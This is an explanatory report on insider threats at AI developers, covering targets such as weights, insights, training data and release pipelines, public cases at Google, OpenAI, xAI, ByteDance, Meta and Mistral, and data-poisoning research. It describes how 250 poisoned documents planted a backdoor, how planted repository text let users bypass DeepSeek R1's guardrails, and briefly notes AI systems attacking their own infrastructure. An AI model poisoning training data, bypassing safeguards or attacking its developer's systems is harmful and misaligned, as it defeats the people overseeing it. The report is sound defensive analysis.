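# Ranking Insider Threats at AI Developers: Staff, Access and Targets

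## What is an insider threat at an AI developer?

An insider threat is the possibility that someone with authorised access to an organisation harms it through that access, whether intentionally, under pressure or carelessly. Banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies have long faced this problem. It is especially serious for AI developers, the companies that train large models such as those behind ChatGPT. A training run can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and it produces a set of files that some employees can copy or alter during their normal work.

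An insider is anyone with authorised access to a developer's systems, premises or information, including contractors and the staff of partner companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses a broader definition in *Defining Insider Threats*, which includes any person who "has or had" authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and gives examples such as a custodian or a repair person with a badge. Past access matters at an AI developer because a researcher who has left still remembers how her team trained the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists former employees among the risks especially relevant to algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train.

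A ranking of people should count the permissions of an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision) as part of the access of whoever can direct it. Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, argues in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that machine accounts and AI agents are insiders too. An agent inside a company may hold the same credentials as an engineer. But a developer cannot run a background check on an agent or take it to court, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks by AI systems on their own infrastructure as a separate problem.

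### Four kinds of insider

Malicious insiders act for personal reasons, including money and grievance. CISA notes that many want to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal, and that others have stolen proprietary data in the false hope of advancing their careers.

A recruited or coerced insider acts for somebody else. RAND's earlier study of how developers can prevent the theft of their models (2024) lists bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates among the methods an attacker might use. A planted candidate was never an honest employee, but he belongs in this category because an outside party directs him. Gekker and colleagues point out that North Korean operatives have already obtained American IT jobs under stolen identities. A coerced employee may have a clean record and no wish to hurt anyone.

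CISA divides careless insiders into the negligent, who know the rules and ignore them, and people who make a mistake, such as mistyping an email address. At an AI developer, the careless act may not involve a computer. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried a great deal about staff who give away techniques in casual conversation or in a conference talk.

An outsider can also take over the account of an honest employee, who may have done nothing worse than click a link. Security Magazine lists compromised accounts alongside malicious and negligent users. That is more useful to a defender than leaving them out, because an intruder who logs in as an engineer can reach whatever the engineer can reach. RAND also notes that measures against insiders reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as them. CISA has no separate heading for compromised accounts, and one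 could reasonably class them as ordinary hacking instead.

While an incident is under way, the four kinds can look identical. Booth says that when someone uses legitimate credentials, defenders struggle to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. Vetting helps mainly against malicious and recruited insiders, and training mainly against carelessness and stolen credentials, but limits on what an account can do apply regardless of who is using it or why. Deception also makes the four kinds harder to tell apart. CISA revised its insider threat guide on 9 September 2026 and added material on AI used to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

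### One model, from data to release

The things an insider can harm depend on which stage of a model's life cycle he works on. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units connected to each other. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the strength of each connection, usually called a "weight". These numbers determine how the model behaves, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model.

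The training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals and computing jobs that produce a model. Developers and data workers first collect, clean and standardise a very large number of examples. Contractors, sometimes in other countries, do much of the labelling. These workers can read and alter examples without access to the model's weights, which do not yet exist.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the developer feeds the data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers choose the design and settings, and infrastructure engineers keep the jobs running. Some developers rent the chips, so a computing provider's staff are also involved. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that engineers can resume from it if a machine fails. A long run can produce many checkpoints, and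 a late one may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model.

The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for a particular use. In post-training, researchers refine it by training it further on chosen examples and by rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they don't, often based on human ratings. Bengio and colleagues describe this stage as highly labour-intensive. Raters judge outputs and researchers write the code that turns those judgements into rewards, so both groups influence what the model will agree or refuse to do. Researchers also save and load checkpoints repeatedly.

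Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Evaluation staff, and sometimes outside testers, have to run the model and may need versions without the usual safety filters. But running a model is different from holding its files, and RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to all of them.

The release pipeline comes last. It consists of the steps by which a finished model, its instructions and its safety filters are approved and put into service. Engineers connect the model to a chat interface, tools and filters that block harmful content. Managers and safety staff sign off, deployment engineers load the weights onto the machines that serve customers, and other engineers monitor and update the system afterwards. If another organisation runs the model on its own premises, some of that organisation's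 staff also become insiders. Job titles vary between companies, and Bengio and colleagues note that the public knows little about how developers build their most advanced models, so exactly who does what at any one firm is partly guesswork.

### Copying, changing and stopping

Security specialists divide harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality is lost when someone copies or reveals what should stay secret, as when an engineer takes a checkpoint to a competitor. Integrity is lost when someone changes a thing without permission and, in the worst case, without anyone noticing. A researcher who secretly alters the reward signals so that the released model favours his interests on some subject has damaged its integrity, even though he has stolen nothing. Availability is lost when the developer can no longer use something it needs. If a dismissed administrator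 deletes the checkpoints of a run in progress, for example, the developer may also lose weeks of computing.

Five more terms help describe how serious a danger is. Suppose a contractor's project has ended, but his account can still open the folder of model checkpoints. The threat is that he copies a checkpoint, and the vulnerability is the permission that nobody removed. Likelihood is the chance that he does this within a stated period, such as a year, and impact is the damage if he does. Risk combines likelihood and impact, in the simplest treatment by multiplying them.

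When RAND asked experts to rate methods of attack, it defined the likelihood of success as the chance that three conditions all hold: the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and danger. An outsider may fail on either of the first two, but an insider has often met both before he forms any bad intention. His likelihood of success then depends mostly on his willingness, which is the hardest of the three for an employer to observe.

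The number of people with access matters for the same reason. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of misusing their access in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 3% with 30 people and about 63% with 1,000. The one in a thousand is invented, and real employees are not independent (a recruiter may approach a whole team), but the example shows how a group of individually trustworthy people can add up to a serious risk.

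### RAND's security levels

Work in this field often uses RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which grade a developer's defences by the most capable attacker they could stop. SL1 should stop an amateur with several days and up to $1,000, and SL2 a capable lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. SL3 should stop ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It is also the first level to cover insiders, although RAND acknowledges that they are among the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, on the scale of 100 specialists, a year and $10 million. SL5 covers top-priority state operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and RAND asks only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most of these. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach.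 Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three, and that SL5 would take at least five years and active government support.

A developer that reaches SL3 may still be vulnerable to some insiders. RAND groups the disgruntled employee with the crime syndicate at that level because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. That placement suits an employee acting alone, but one recruited by a foreign intelligence service combines an insider's access with the money and patience of an SL4 or SL5 attacker. The levels also grade defences against theft. Both RAND studies largely set integrity and availability aside, so a developer could do well on the scale and still be exposed to an insider who changes a model without copying it.

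### Why a developer has to rank

When RAND asked experts from government, the security industry and AI companies whether developers should take access to model weights away from nearly everyone, they disagreed sharply. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests that software that lets staff use the weights without copying them would ease much of this disagreement.

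That helps less with know-how, which engineers must understand in order to apply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protections for algorithmic insights to have little effect on daily work at the two lowest levels and a noticeable effect at the third. At the fourth and fifth, they expect the protections to reshape how an organisation operates, with restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive personnel security can slow research, put off talented recruits and create single points of failure, where work depends on the few people with clearance.

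So a developer has to protect some things more than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But RAND's levels do not give the order in which a developer should adopt security measures. The 2026 study deliberately leaves the measures within each level unranked, and the experts behind the 2024 study agreed more readily on which measures belonged at a level than on which were most effective.

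RAND's work provides a reasonable argument against ranking threats. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and a single forgotten copy of the weights can undo an otherwise excellent system. This is a reason not to rank too early, when the list includes only the obvious dangers. But a security team with a fixed budget still has to choose which gap to close first.

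## What have insiders at AI developers done so far?

Few insider cases at AI developers have become public, often with only one side's account. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is the only person in the AI cases below whom a court has found guilty. The rest are accusations that haven't been tried in court, or events known mainly from the company's own explanation. No public case shows an employee leaving with the weights of a leading model, but weights have leaked at least twice through people outside the company that trained them.

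### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding started at Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Justice Department's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), describes part of his job as making GPUs, the graphics chips on which many developers train their models, run machine learning efficiently. For this he had permission to read confidential material about the hardware, the software that managed it and the AI models it supported. Google restricted its most sensitive documents to employees whose duties related to them, but Ding, a mid-level engineer, already had access to what he took because his duties qualified him.

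Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. Prosecutors first counted more than 500, and the US Justice Department raised the count to more than 1,000 in a second indictment in February 2025. The Wire China's detailed account of the trial gives a total of over 1,200 documents and 14,000 pages. Only some of this material contained trade secrets, amounting to more than 2,000 pages according to the US Justice Department's announcement of the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Those pages described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They could have helped a rival build a better machine for training models, but none of the charges concerned model weights.

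Ding seems to have wanted a better job. The Wire China reports that he began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020, and that the recruiter put him in touch with six companies over the next year or so, with little success. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to the chairman in May, the month of the first uploads, and in June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month. By the end of May 2023 he had left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for training large models. He didn't tell Google about either company. He fits CISA's warning about people who steal data in the hope of advancing their careers, but Rongshu was also courting him, so it is hard to classify him as either a malicious insider or a recruited one.

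One exchange from the trial shows why know-how is hard to protect. In August 2022 the chairman asked Ding to brief his staff on an internal Google library, and asked whether confidentiality rules applied. Ding answered that the rules covered the documents but not a former employee's knowledge.

### How Google found out

Google missed a chance to catch Ding in early December 2023. Its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account, some with information about employees, and suspected he might be planning to leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. Google's records already contained evidence of his earlier uploads, but nobody had found it.

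The consequences may have been serious. Ding resigned on 26 December. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, so he must have done it after the interview.

At the end of December somebody outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investors' event in Beijing. Google suspended his access to its intranet about an hour later. But his laptop still worked, and the next morning he used it to delete thousands of files before Google locked it remotely. Investigators then searched his network history and found the uploads. They also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on days when Ding was in China. That employee, an intern, testified that it was not unusual for employees to do this for each other.

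By then, about 19 months had passed since the first upload and nearly eight since the last of the main series. Ding had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks cases of Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work on its insider threat had been "horrific", though he was judging with hindsight. Google's witnesses testified that the software tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, and an engineer copying documents he works with is not obviously suspicious. Google's failure to flag the mismatch between Ding's badge and his network connection is harder to excuse, because prosecutors wrote in the indictment that Google would generate an alert when the two were in different places.

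### What the courts decided about Ding

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The espionage counts required proof that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the evidence for this was insufficient and overturned those convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He let the seven theft convictions stand.

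Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years and the defence for home confinement, according to Atkins (2026), in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a fine. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500.

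The judge's own descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the August ruling on whether Ding had worked for a government, he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing, when explaining why Ding should go to prison, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" to steal Google's property, Mint reports. Both descriptions are useful to a security team, since a disorganised thief still went unnoticed for a year and a half.

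The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus and on three linked companies. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

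It is far less clear how much the theft harmed Google. Ding's lawyers said that he had kept notes to remember his own work, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the alleged secrets to anybody or even opened them after the upload. An expert for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents at issue. The jury convicted him anyway, and theft is a crime whether or not the thief builds a successful business from it. The case is still good evidence that an ordinary engineer can take valuable material over a long period.

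### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025 and worked as an engineering lead. Prosecutors say that around 28 September 2026 he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices. People used the room to discuss technical research, product plans, business strategy and commercial partnerships, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, examined it, came to believe Alfozan was responsible and went to the FBI. Federal authorities arrested him on 9 October, although The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) gives the date as 8 October. OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

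That device was allegedly in place for two days before it was discovered, compared with Google's 19 months. EFE's *El saudí acusado de grabar reuniones de OpenAI afrontará juicio en enero* (2026) reports that investigators found hundreds of audio files on a computer belonging to Alfozan, including dozens of conversations and meetings held at OpenAI during September, and that OpenAI had found a second device in his bag. If some of those files predate 28 September, OpenAI took longer than two days to notice that it was being recorded.

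Alfozan is charged with one count of illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the device was allegedly meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had national security implications. Prosecutors told the court that a member of the Saudi military had booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son, due to leave several days after his arrest. On 19 October, Judge Alex Tse refused to release him because of the risk that he would not appear in court.

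A month later, in November, prosecutors said they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for another state, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer.

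Those statements from the prosecution are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, because an engineering lead may have trade secrets on a computer for legitimate reasons, and possessing them is different from stealing them. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, says that most or all of the government's concerns will prove illusory. OpenAI has reported no sign that Alfozan took model weights. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

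Whatever the court decides, somebody put a recorder in a room where OpenAI's executives met. The experts RAND consulted about algorithmic insights worried about staff who talk too freely, but a recorder could have captured what was said in that room even if everyone there followed every rule about whom to talk to. Restrictions on who can copy weights would not have prevented the recording.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

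Ding and Alfozan were both charged with crimes. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped to develop and train its chatbot, Grok. According to the complaint, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device in late July, days before he resigned, having sold about $7 million of xAI shares and accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI said that it discovered the copying about two weeks later, when it reviewed its logs, and that Li admitted in a meeting to taking files.

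In early September a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order is meant to prevent possible harm while the case proceeds and is not a finding that the allegations are true. The alleged pattern resembles Ding's, in that an engineer with ordinary access had another employer waiting and copied files before resigning. If xAI's account is right, it discovered the copying in about two weeks, whereas Google missed Ding's for over a year, perhaps because Li's resignation gave xAI a reason to look.

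### Interference with training at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has accused an intern of sabotage. It dismissed him in August 2024 and confirmed in October that the reason was malicious interference with model training in a research project. He belonged to a team working on technology for commercial products, which gave him access to that team's code and training jobs. ByteDance said that he had resented how the team allocated computing resources and had tampered with code during June and July.

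Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted a cluster of 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected. In November it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

The size of the loss is unknown, because rumours tend to exaggerate and a company has an interest in telling its customers that nothing important broke. Even by ByteDance's account, an intern wasted his colleagues' computing for weeks, though a developer that ranked insider threats by seniority would probably have put him near the bottom.

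### Unauthorised changes to Grok

The two incidents at xAI in 2025 involved changes to Grok's system prompt and required no training. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the model processes before a user's message. Editing a few sentences of it can change a product's behaviour at once for every user.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then head of engineering at xAI, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, believing it would help. xAI reversed the change. If Babuschkin was right, the employee was careless about the rules but meant the company no harm.

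On 14 May someone changed the prompt again, and Grok's account on the social network X began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. Users noticed within hours. xAI did not name the person responsible, but said the next day that the change had violated its internal policies and bypassed its review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from altering them without review and to set up a team to monitor the answers at all hours.

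There is some reason to doubt xAI's account of the two incidents, because no outsider has confirmed it and a company embarrassed by its product may find it convenient to blame a rogue employee. But the account also reflects badly on xAI, since it amounts to an admission that, twice in about three months, one person could change the public behaviour of a major chatbot without anyone else's approval. That weakness matters more to a defender than the employee's identity or politics.

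Both changes were easy to spot because they affected what users could read. An insider who altered the reward signals during training might produce a much subtler bias that no user could find by reading a prompt. No such case has become public.

### Weights that leaked through outside recipients

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and people began to copy them. Meta has not publicly identified the source. It could ask websites to remove copies, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded.

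Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it came from his company. He said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral responded with good humour and announced no legal action.

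Neither leak required anyone at the developer to do anything wrong. The recipients had permission to hold the weights, which makes them insiders under the definition used here, but the developers did not control their hiring or security. The damage was limited because Meta published the weights of the next version in July 2023 and Mistral's model was already out of date. A leak by the same route would be far more serious for a model whose developer intends to keep it closed.

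### A comparison from Twitter

No AI case has yet established that an insider used their access on behalf of a state, but prosecutors accused two employees of Twitter (now X), which was not an AI developer, of doing so. Ahmad Abouammo worked on partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case Released on Bond*, the US government alleged that Abouammo used his access to help Saudi Arabia obtain private information about its critics.

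Prosecutors accused Abouammo of looking at two accounts and Alzabarah of looking at more than 6,000 over roughly six months in 2015. The information Alzabarah allegedly viewed included details that could help identify and locate dissidents. When Twitter confronted him that December, he left the United States almost immediately, and he has not stood trial. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022 of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, among other crimes. The court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, and he appealed.

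If the accusations are accurate, the same government recruited both men, and the one with an engineer's access looked at about 3,000 times as many accounts. The comparison with AI developers is limited, because a user's birth date is much easier to remember and pass on than terabytes of weights. But a foreign service that could recruit staff at a social network can presumably try the same at a company with more valuable secrets.

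### The cases side by side

| Case | Role and reach | What the person took or changed | How it came to notice, and when | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Mid-level engineer; documents on chips and data centres | Over 1,000 confidential files, including trade secrets | Outside tip, about 19 months after the first upload | Seven theft convictions stand; sentence of just under a year; both sides appealing |
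| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineering lead; executive meeting room | Allegedly, recordings of dozens of meetings | OpenAI found a device about two days after its alleged installation | Not-guilty plea to one count; free on bond; trial due in January 2027 |
| Li, xAI | Engineer; files on Grok | Allegedly, confidential files | Review of logs, about two weeks later | Civil suit since August 2025; temporary order that September |
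| Intern, ByteDance | Intern; one team's code and training jobs | Allegedly, code used in training | ByteDance traced it to him after weeks of interference | Dismissal in August 2024; civil suit that November |
| Grok, February 2025 | xAI employee; system prompt | Instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | No public legal action |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unnamed person; system prompt | Instruction on a political subject | Users saw odd replies within hours | No public legal action |
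| LLaMA, Meta | Unknown source; weights offered to researchers | Full weights | Public link, about a week after the announcement | No public charge |
| Mistral | Customer's employee; early-access model | Compressed weights of an old model | Public upload; confirmation within days | No public legal action |
| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Partnerships manager and engineer; user data | Allegedly, data from two accounts and from over 6,000 | Twitter confronted Alzabarah after about six months | Abouammo convicted in 2022; Alzabarah abroad |

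### What so few cases can show

Leaving Twitter aside, the table contains eight incidents. Dividing them by the number of people who work at AI developers would not give the true incident rate, because outsiders can count an incident only if the developer or someone else notices it and it then becomes public. If *N* is the true number of incidents, *d* the chance that someone notices one and *r* the chance that a noticed incident becomes public, the expected number of known cases is *N* × *d* × *r*.

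Nobody knows *d* or *r*. If people notice 90% of incidents and 90% of those become public, eight known cases suggest about ten in total. If people notice only 50% and 20% of those become public, the same eight cases suggest about 80. These percentages are invented, but neither pair is absurd, so the attempt rates used in scoring have to draw on more than this list.

Counting known cases is even less useful for judging the scenario that many people fear most, in which an employee copies the weights of a leading model. No such theft is known, but that could mean either that none has happened or that several have gone undetected. A thief who took weights for a foreign government would have every reason to keep quiet, and so would the government.

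The filters also favour some kinds of incident over others. The Grok changes and the two leaks became public because their effects were public. Google learned of Ding's main thefts only because he advertised his experience at Google on a stage in Beijing. Nothing comparable exposes quiet copying or small changes to training data, so these are probably underrepresented, though it is impossible to say by how much. The intervals in the table are also too short, because they leave out incidents that nobody has discovered yet, including those that will take the longest to discover.

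Publicity also depends on the choices of companies and prosecutors. A company may prefer to keep a dismissal quiet, as ByteDance did for about two months. Prosecutors decide which cases to pursue, and The Wire China points out that the US Justice Department particularly wanted cases like Ding's after its earlier China Initiative, in which prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. A developer that used the nationalities of the defendants in this list to decide which of its staff to distrust would partly be copying prosecutors' priorities, and would be ignoring the anonymous people behind the LLaMA leak and the second Grok incident.

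One confirmed case is enough to show that a kind of theft or leak is possible. Ding's conviction shows that a thief does not need unusual permissions, and the Mistral leak, if Mensch described it correctly, shows that a thief does not need to be employed by the developer. Even the unproven accusations are useful, because a security team can check its own meeting rooms without first deciding whether Alfozan is guilty.

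## Which targets matter most?

An insider at an AI developer has six main targets: the model weights; the algorithmic insights used to make them; the training data, reward signals and code; the release pipeline; internal versions of a model that lack safety training; and the systems that hold keys, permissions and logs. The table compares them on five points. Outsiders know little about how many employees can reach each target, so the entries on staff are estimates based on what the work requires.

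| Target | What an insider gains | Staff who need it | Size | Can the developer undo the harm? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model, free of the developer's controls | Few need the files themselves | Terabytes | No, once a copy is outside | Fairly likely, if the copy crosses a monitored network |
| Algorithmic insights | The ability to build better models | Most researchers and many engineers, each for a part | A sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | No, but the value fades | Rarely |
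| Training data, rewards and code | Lasting influence over the model's behaviour | Researchers, engineers and data contractors | A harmful change may be a few hundred documents | By retraining, if someone knows when the change began | Probably not, if the effect is narrow |
| Release pipeline | Immediate influence over what users receive | Deployment engineers, product and safety staff | A few sentences, or a whole substituted model | Quickly, apart from the effects on users meanwhile | Often within hours, if many users see the effect |
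| Internal models without safety training | A capable assistant that rarely refuses | Evaluators and some researchers | Nothing needs to leave the company | Not an attack already carried out | Only if someone reviews how staff use the model |
| Keys, permissions and logs | A route to most of the other targets, and a way to hide it | A few administrators | A few characters or lines | New keys restore control, but deleted records may be gone | Unlikely, if the insider controls the logs |

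### RAND's case for weights

One of two reasons RAND gave in 2024 for studying weights before anything else was their value to a thief. The weights combine everything expensive about a model: a vast training set, many improvements in technique, and computing that, for GPT-4, would have taken a single chip thousands of years. A thief with a copy pays only the running cost, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). He can also use the model without restrictions or monitoring, so the theft may endanger the public as well as the company.

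RAND's other reason was that weights are easier to defend, because they are large and a developer can keep them in a few places. Sending a two-terabyte model over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 44 hours, which gives a security team some chance of spotting the theft. The model's architecture is far smaller, an engineer can remember it, and many more people need to know it. Training data often comes from the public web or from companies that sell it to others, so the developer never had exclusive control of it.

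The value of the weights to a thief is a reason to think their loss would be especially damaging. The ease of defending them is a reason to think money spent on their defense will achieve something, but it doesn't show whether an attack on some other target would do more harm. RAND gave these reasons only to explain the scope of a study, so a developer that cites it as evidence that weights are the most important target overall is claiming more than RAND did.

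The large size of model weights also does nothing to stop leaks by customers or research partners who already have permission to hold the files, as happened with LLaMA and Mistral. RAND notes that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

### Insights that fit in a conversation

In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights and found that most of the advantages defenders have in protecting weights do not apply to them. Some insights are large, such as a complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but others can be explained in a few sentences, and the short ones are not reliably less valuable. Participants in RAND's workshop said that even something as important as the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an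 overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

The same insight may also exist in several forms. A training recipe can be in the code, in an internal document and in the memories of the people who wrote it, so securing the code does not protect the recipe in the other two places.

Insights are valuable because they save computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose techniques were a year out of date would have needed about 2.8 times as much computing (2^(12/8)) to build an equally good model. However, a single employee is unlikely to know a whole year's advances, and the trend may not have continued at the same rate.

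Stolen insights stay useful for longer than stolen weights, although the weights can be used immediately. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. An adversary who had obtained this method before its inventors published it could have made every language model he later trained much more useful. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model.

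Which targets matter most depends heavily on who receives the stolen material. A training recipe is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to follow it, although they might sell it to someone who has them. A large foreign laboratory may prefer the recipe, while a criminal group would almost certainly prefer the weights.

Insights also lose their value when another company discovers the same technique independently or a better one replaces it. RAND says some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. A developer can't make a leaked insight secret again, but the leak may eventually stop mattering.

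### The case for integrity

If the danger is theft, weights and insights matter most. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that companies and governments pay too little attention to unauthorised changes to a model. Outages cost a company revenue immediately, so companies already work hard to prevent them. A corrupted model would embarrass a company only after someone discovered the corruption.

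Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker's interests. Sabotage tends to show up when the developer measures the model's performance. Crude edits to the weights also tend to show up, because engineers can compare the model with earlier checkpoints. Changes to the training data are harder to find, because the model learns the unwanted behaviour along with everything else.

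An outsider can attempt this by putting text on the web and hoping that a developer trains on it. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model on those repositories, and users could then bypass some of the model's safety guardrails. But an outsider can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters. Most of the data for post-training comes from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check this data less carefully than they check text from the web. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, since developers know that strangers write the text on the web and may trust a dataset more if their own staff assembled it.

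### How many documents does it take?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment on this question with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a model's training data or only a fixed number of documents. If the attacker needs a fixed share, the largest models are the safest, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text.

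The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also had versions trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. These documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Here, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

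The researchers then compared each model's output with and without the trigger, using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

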